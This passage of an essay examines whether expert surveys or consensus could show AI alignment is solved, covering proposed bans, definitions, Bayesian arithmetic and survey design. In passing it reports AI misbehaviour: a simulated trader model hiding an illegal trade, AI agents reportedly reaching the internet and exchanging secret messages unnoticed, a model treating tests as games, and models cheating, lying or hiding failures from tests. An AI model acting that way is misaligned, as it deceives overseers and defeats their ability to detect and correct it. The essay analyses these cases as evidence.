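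The formula also shows why diversity can matter more than numbers. The 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.1 count for 9.9, and adding another 1,000 from the same community would raise this only to 9.96. Adding 50 people from a separate research tradition instead would raise it to 18.4, because those 50 count for 8.5 on their own. This assumes that they are as accurate as the first group and also have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, that their errors are unrelated to the first group's, and that each group's average is weighted by its effective number rather than its headcount.

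## What a survey or statement could show about alignment being solved

Expert agreement on AI safety could one day have legal force. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which Hardin quotes in full, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". If a government wrote that condition into law, officials would have to decide which scientists to count, what to ask them and how many must agree, because the statement doesn't specify.

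The choice of which scientists to poll could by itself determine the result. Alignment researchers made up at most about 3% of the respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In a poll with the same makeup, every alignment researcher could answer "no" and overall agreement could still reach 97%, above Vickers's 95% threshold. Officials could poll only alignment researchers instead, but many of them work for companies that want to build superintelligence.

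Signatories asked for agreement that superintelligence "will" be built safely, which is a stronger claim than that it "can" be. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, reports that Stuart Russell thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Russell would presumably agree with "can" but, without such regulation, not with "will". Judging whether it will be built safely requires predicting what companies and governments will do, which alignment researchers have no special knowledge of.

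A strict threshold could also keep a prohibition in place for too long. Even agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just short of 95% in Vickers's poll, so a 95% rule might block superintelligence even after nearly all serious doubt had gone. An 80% rule, though, would let governments go ahead even if one specialist in five advised against it.

### What sponsors and lawmakers have specified

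MIRI researchers have come closest to saying what would satisfy the condition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they cite the 2025 statement and describe how a prohibition could work. They suggest governments might lift it once the alignment field had been solving problems for years and had reached "an established consensus" that its methods work for superintelligence. Governments might also wait for strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. The researchers leave the details open.

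The MIRI researchers also write that there is already "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Their evidence includes the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the AI Impacts finding that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If several hundred signatures and a 38% minority can establish a broad consensus about danger, a company could argue that similar evidence should establish one about safety. The researchers would surely want more than that before lifting a ban, and they could defend the difference, because wrongly believing that superintelligence is safe would do far more harm than wrongly believing that it is dangerous. But a law would have to state the higher standard explicitly.

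*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more detailed. Under it, the technical staff of an international agency would propose changes to the limits on AI training. A council of 15 states would try for 24 hours to reach consensus on the changes and then vote. The quorum is ten states and a change needs only a majority of those voting, so six governments could loosen the limits. "Consensus" here means agreement among states, and scientists only advise.

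Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the 2025 condition in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, but the bill does not apply it. The bill would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centres, and expressly ended the moratorium. Congress would decide when these requirements had been met, rather than the scientific community.

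Sanders then unveiled a permanent ban on superintelligence in September, which he proposed with Representative Greg Casar, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes an expert advisory board at a new federal agency but lists no scientific condition for lifting the ban. The temporary pause on other advanced AI, by contrast, would end once the agency has rules and a review process in place.

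Similarly, the first purpose listed in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to "achieve and maintain" the effective prevention of superintelligence in the UK. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

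These texts also define superintelligence differently. The 2025 statement defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar include AI that only matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say AI already does. The draft treaty covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A scientist could therefore believe that developers can safely build the system Sanders and Casar describe, but not the one the treaty describes.

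### Four claims inside "alignment is solved"

A researcher who calls alignment solved may mean any of the following claims, and could believe one without believing the next.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models behave as their developers intend | Tests, and records of ordinary use | Whether stronger models will do the same |
| Known methods will work on much stronger models | Trends as models improve, and theory | Whether companies will use the methods |
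| People would notice if the methods failed | Trials in which one team plants a flaw and another looks for it | Whether anyone could still fix the problem |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimate of the risk, and a judgement about who may impose it | Whether the public agrees |

The claim about acceptable risk is partly a value judgment. Two researchers may both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, but one may accept it for the sake of curing diseases while the other finds it outrageous. Russell told an interviewer that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Making a 5% risk a million times smaller would leave a risk of 1 in 20 million.

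In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between failing at alignment, solving it, avoiding it and handling it. People *fail* if AIs that seek power in ways nobody intended become the dominant actors on the planet. They *solve* the problem if they prevent this and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence by building superintelligent agents whose main useful abilities they can safely use. If they never build such agents, they have *avoided* the problem, as everyone had when Carlsmith was writing. If they build them but can trust them only with limited work, such as mathematical research, they have *handled* it.

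Carlsmith deliberately leaves out five stricter standards that other people sometimes have in mind:

- being able to scale up safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build
- having safety methods so cheap that careful developers can keep up with reckless ones
- being secure against loss of control for ever
- being secure against it for the first few decades
- building AIs that fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection

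A company could therefore solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense while a rival's rogue AI was already spreading. A researcher using that definition could truthfully say alignment was solved and still expect a catastrophe within years. Another researcher, who takes alignment to mean AI with perfect values, might say the same company hadn't solved it.

Carlsmith's definition also can't serve as the condition for lifting a ban on building superintelligent agents. Under his definition, alignment isn't solved until someone has built them, so the ban would never expire. Governments would need a forecast, and the best available evidence for it would come from weaker systems.

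A vague statement would hide disagreement about these four claims. Suppose organisers circulate the sentence "Researchers now know how to align AI systems" among 1,000 specialists, of whom 800 accept the claim about today's models, 400 the claim about stronger ones, 300 the claim about noticing failure and 200 the claim about acceptable risk. The organisers could collect 800 signatures from people who read the sentence as being about today's models, even though at most 200 accept all four claims.

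Alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes in his profile on the site of the training programme MATS, "Alignment is solved for models in the current paradigm." He adds that aligning future models means forecasting what they will look like and fixing problems before they appear. Quoting only "Alignment is solved" would turn his claim about current models into one about all models.

### The 2026 argument over whether alignment is nearly solved

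Garriga-Alonso set out his case in late 2025 in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He argues that training on human text gives models a good grasp of right and wrong, and that further training easily pushes them towards what is right. He adds that each generation of aligned models can then help to align the next. According to Transformer, he quit his AI safety job that December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

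As evidence, Garriga-Alonso cites a well-known test in which a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade and hid it. He thinks the model had reasonably inferred that its managers wanted this. He cites a finding that the rate of such behaviour rose to nearly 100% when the model was clearly told to do it and fell to nearly 0% when it was clearly told not to. He also describes an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model to avoid setting off a lie detector that reads its internal activity. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model didn't learn to fool the detector.

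These results support the claim about today's models better than the claim about stronger ones. Clear instructions help only in situations that developers have foreseen. A detector that one model failed to fool might not work on a more capable one. Garriga-Alonso anticipates the objection that models behave well only because they're too weak to take over. He replies that they're also too weak to keep a plot out of their written reasoning, and researchers have never seen them plot a world takeover there. He admits he isn't fully convinced of his own thesis, and still wants researchers to take the obvious precautions and watch for warning signs.

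In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who ran a programme on AI safety at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower estimate applies even if nobody makes further progress on alignment.

Several researchers replied that the hard part hasn't started. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, agreed that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods for supervising stronger AI had worked better than he expected, but that much would break down once models were far beyond human level. Simon Lermen, who debated Garriga-Alonso, argued that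 people may get only one attempt and current methods are too weak to scale.

The two sides are therefore closer on today's models than on future ones, but they still don't fully agree about today's. The MIRI researchers deny that training makes even current systems robustly aligned, and point to models that cheat on tasks and lie to users.

People who have become more hopeful can also disagree about how much work is left. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post from early 2026, says language models and recent research have made the problem look easier, but estimates that only 10–20% of the work is done and that progress is too slow to finish before superintelligence arrives. A pollster who asked "Are you more optimistic than you were?" would count the post's author and Garriga-Alonso as agreeing.

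Dalrymple has since become even more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, which introduces a podcast interview from later in 2026, puts his estimate at under 5%, down from the seventies in 2022. Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote the summary, and Dalrymple had praised that model as "back on track" after two worse ones, a conflict of interest disclosed in the text.

Dalrymple's low figure also depends on what counts as doom. He considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. On the AI Impacts question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", someone with his views could answer below 5% or close to 100%, depending on whether they count gradual disempowerment as severe.

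Events in 2026 have weakened the argument from the absence of visible scheming. In July, the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, according to a September press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The senator's staff had reason to choose the most alarming details, and the incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power. But it is directly relevant to whether people would notice a failure, because OpenAI was best placed to notice this one and took nearly two weeks to do so.

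Good behaviour in tests has also become harder to interpret. The Cognitive Revolution describes business simulations in which Anthropic's Claude plays ruthlessly while OpenAI's GPT plays fair, although many people consider Claude the better aligned. Dalrymple's explanation is that Anthropic sometimes tells Claude during training that it is in a test where breaking things is fine, and that Claude has learned to treat tests as games. If he's right, Claude's conduct in a simulation may reveal little about its conduct in a real business. Tests could also miss bad behaviour in a model that plays fair only when it suspects it is being tested.

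### How much agreement should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% probability that alignment is solved, in some clearly defined sense. A survey then finds that 90% of alignment researchers think it is. If alignment really were solved, such a result might come up 60% of the time, since researchers could stay cautious for years. If it weren't solved, the result might still come up 10% of the time. Then

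P(solved, given 90% agreement) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

The survey has quadrupled the outsider's confidence, but the researchers are still more likely to be wrong than right. If false consensus occurred only 2% of the time, the same result would raise the probability to 0.06 / 0.078, or 77%. The table shows the results for other starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | False consensus 30% of the time | 10% of the time | 2% of the time |
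|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 23% |
| 10% | 18% | 40% | 77% |
| 50% | 67% | 86% | 97% |

The rate of false consensus, meaning how often researchers would agree that alignment is solved when it isn't, matters much more than the rate of true consensus. Even if researchers always agreed when alignment was solved, a 10% rate of false consensus would limit the probability that they were right to 53%. A government that wanted to be 99% sure would need a false consensus rate of no more than about 1 in 1,500.

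Nobody can measure this rate, because no field has yet declared superintelligence safe and turned out to be right or wrong. But researchers' incentives affect it. Company staff could make fortunes if everyone agreed that alignment was solved, which makes false consensus more likely. Researchers outside the companies face the opposite pressure. Garriga-Alonso warns that people have an incentive to exaggerate the problem they work on, because it keeps their jobs secure. Agreement between the two groups would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement within either.

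Departures can also skew a poll. Garriga-Alonso quit because he was hopeful, and if most people who leave the field are hopeful, a poll of those who remain will understate confidence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he was alarmed. A poll of company staff will overstate confidence if most of those who leave the companies are worried.

A list of signatures is especially weak evidence, since organisers could probably find 500 people to sign a hopeful sentence whether or not alignment were solved. Suppose they would succeed 80% of the time if it were solved and 50% of the time if it weren't. Their success would then raise the probability that alignment is solved from 10% to only 15%. An anonymous survey of a fixed list of people is stronger evidence because it also counts those who disagree.

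Better polling can't correct for a failure that researchers can't detect. Suppose that when alignment isn't solved, there is a 10% chance that the models hide this so well that every test gives the same result as if it were. In those cases, researchers would agree that alignment is solved 60% of the time, as they would if it really were. Even if an ideal survey never found false consensus in any other case, the overall rate of false consensus would be 10% × 60%, or 6%, and the outsider's probability that alignment is solved could rise no higher than 53%. Polling more researchers wouldn't help, because the hidden failure would mislead all of them. To reach 77%, the chance of such a failure would have to fall to about 3%, which would require better tests of the models.

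Real results will probably be less clear than 90% agreement. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older forum post, predicts a "fairly ambiguous situation" in which nobody can be confident that alignment is solved, and warns that this could be fatal. If 60% of researchers agreed, and that result was equally likely whether or not alignment was solved, the outsider's probability would stay at 10%, and companies would still have to decide whether to go ahead.

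### Trusting experts or inspecting the evidence

Some people would say expert agreement is still the best guide outsiders can have. A minister can't examine the inside of a model, and even knowing which safety test to believe takes expertise. Vickers makes this case for established science. Counting expert opinion also protects outsiders from selective evidence. A company that has run 100 tests can publicise the three that went best, but specialists will ask about the other 97.

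Others would count only tests and arguments that anyone can inspect. Dalrymple's change of mind illustrates their worry. He based it largely on long conversations with new models and calls his evidence so empirical that "I can't even transfer the evidence". He warns listeners not to change their views because of how convinced he is. If 500 researchers became confident in the same way, outsiders would have 500 reports of private impressions they couldn't check. Their confidence would also fail Miller's condition that different kinds of evidence should appear to agree.

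Dalrymple's earlier programme offers a possible alternative. It aimed to contain a powerful AI and accept only answers that come with proofs that they are correct. A computer can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or poll experts about it. But a proof covers only what people managed to specify. Dalrymple estimates that 5–12% of GDP could eventually run on such solutions, which leaves most of the economy to other methods.

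For alignment, the case for inspection seems stronger. Vickers's argument for deference rests on the historical record, and alignment researchers have no comparable record with superintelligence. The MIRI researchers seem to recognise this, since they list a track record as well as consensus among their possible conditions. Still, outsiders need specialists to judge whether a test was fair and whether its results would carry over to stronger models. Pollsters could make better use of those specialists by giving them full access to the tests and asking whether they found a flaw, instead of asking only whether they believe alignment is solved.

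### A survey that could help

The organisers of a useful survey would publish a fixed list of invitees before writing the questions. They might invite 600 people who do technical safety work, 150 who left it in the past three years, and 150 outsiders with relevant skills, such as computer security. Including people who have left would bring in both Garriga-Alonso and Coxon. The organisers would report results separately for company staff and everyone else.

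Respondents would answer separate questions about the four claims:

1. *How often do today's most capable models do something in ordinary use that their developers would clearly reject?*
2. *If a company used only today's methods to train an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, what is the probability that it would stay under human control for ten years?*
3. *If such an AI were secretly working against its developers, what is the probability that today's tests would reveal this before its release?*
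4. *What is your estimate of the chance that building such an AI in the next five years leads to permanent loss of control, and what is the highest chance you would accept?*

Respondents answer the last question with two numbers, so that readers can tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Unlike AE Studio's "on track" statement, none of the four questions combines research progress with the arrival date of AGI.

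The organisers would also vary the wording at random. Half the respondents might estimate the probability that tests *would reveal* a hidden failure, and the other half the probability that tests *would miss* it. The two averages should add up to about 100%, and if they don't, the wording is influencing the answers. With 360 people in each half, the survey could reliably detect a wording effect of about five percentage points on a question where 90% agree. The organisers would also include a few settled and a few disputed statements from elsewhere in computer science, to see how much the same people agree on each kind.

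An independent body would hold the answers so that employers could not see who said what. It would publish totals only for groups large enough to hide individuals. It should also spend heavily on getting replies. If 720 of the 900 answered and 90% of them agreed with a claim, agreement among everyone invited could be between 72% and 92%. With the same 90% agreement among respondents, the organisers would need about 800 replies, a response rate of 89%, to guarantee that at least 80% of the whole list agreed. Few surveys come close to that rate, but the organisers could telephone everyone on a list of 900.

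Each respondent would name the strongest reason for their answer and the result that would most change their mind. If 500 people all relied on the same unpublished test from one company, their agreement would count as little more than one piece of evidence, because their answers would not be independent, which is what the effective-number formula corrects for. Respondents who disagreed with the majority could write a reply, which the organisers would publish at the same length as the main findings. They could also propose tests, and the organisers would arrange for independent teams to run the best of them before the next round.

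The survey would question the same people every six months and after any serious incident, and would report how many had changed their views in each direction. Officials who planned to rely on it could announce in advance the level of agreement they needed, and require it to hold for several rounds among both company staff and outsiders. The rounds after an incident would be especially informative. If another group of AI agents went unnoticed for two weeks and confidence in the tests stayed the same, the organisers should ask respondents why, because outsiders can learn very little from agreement that no evidence can change.
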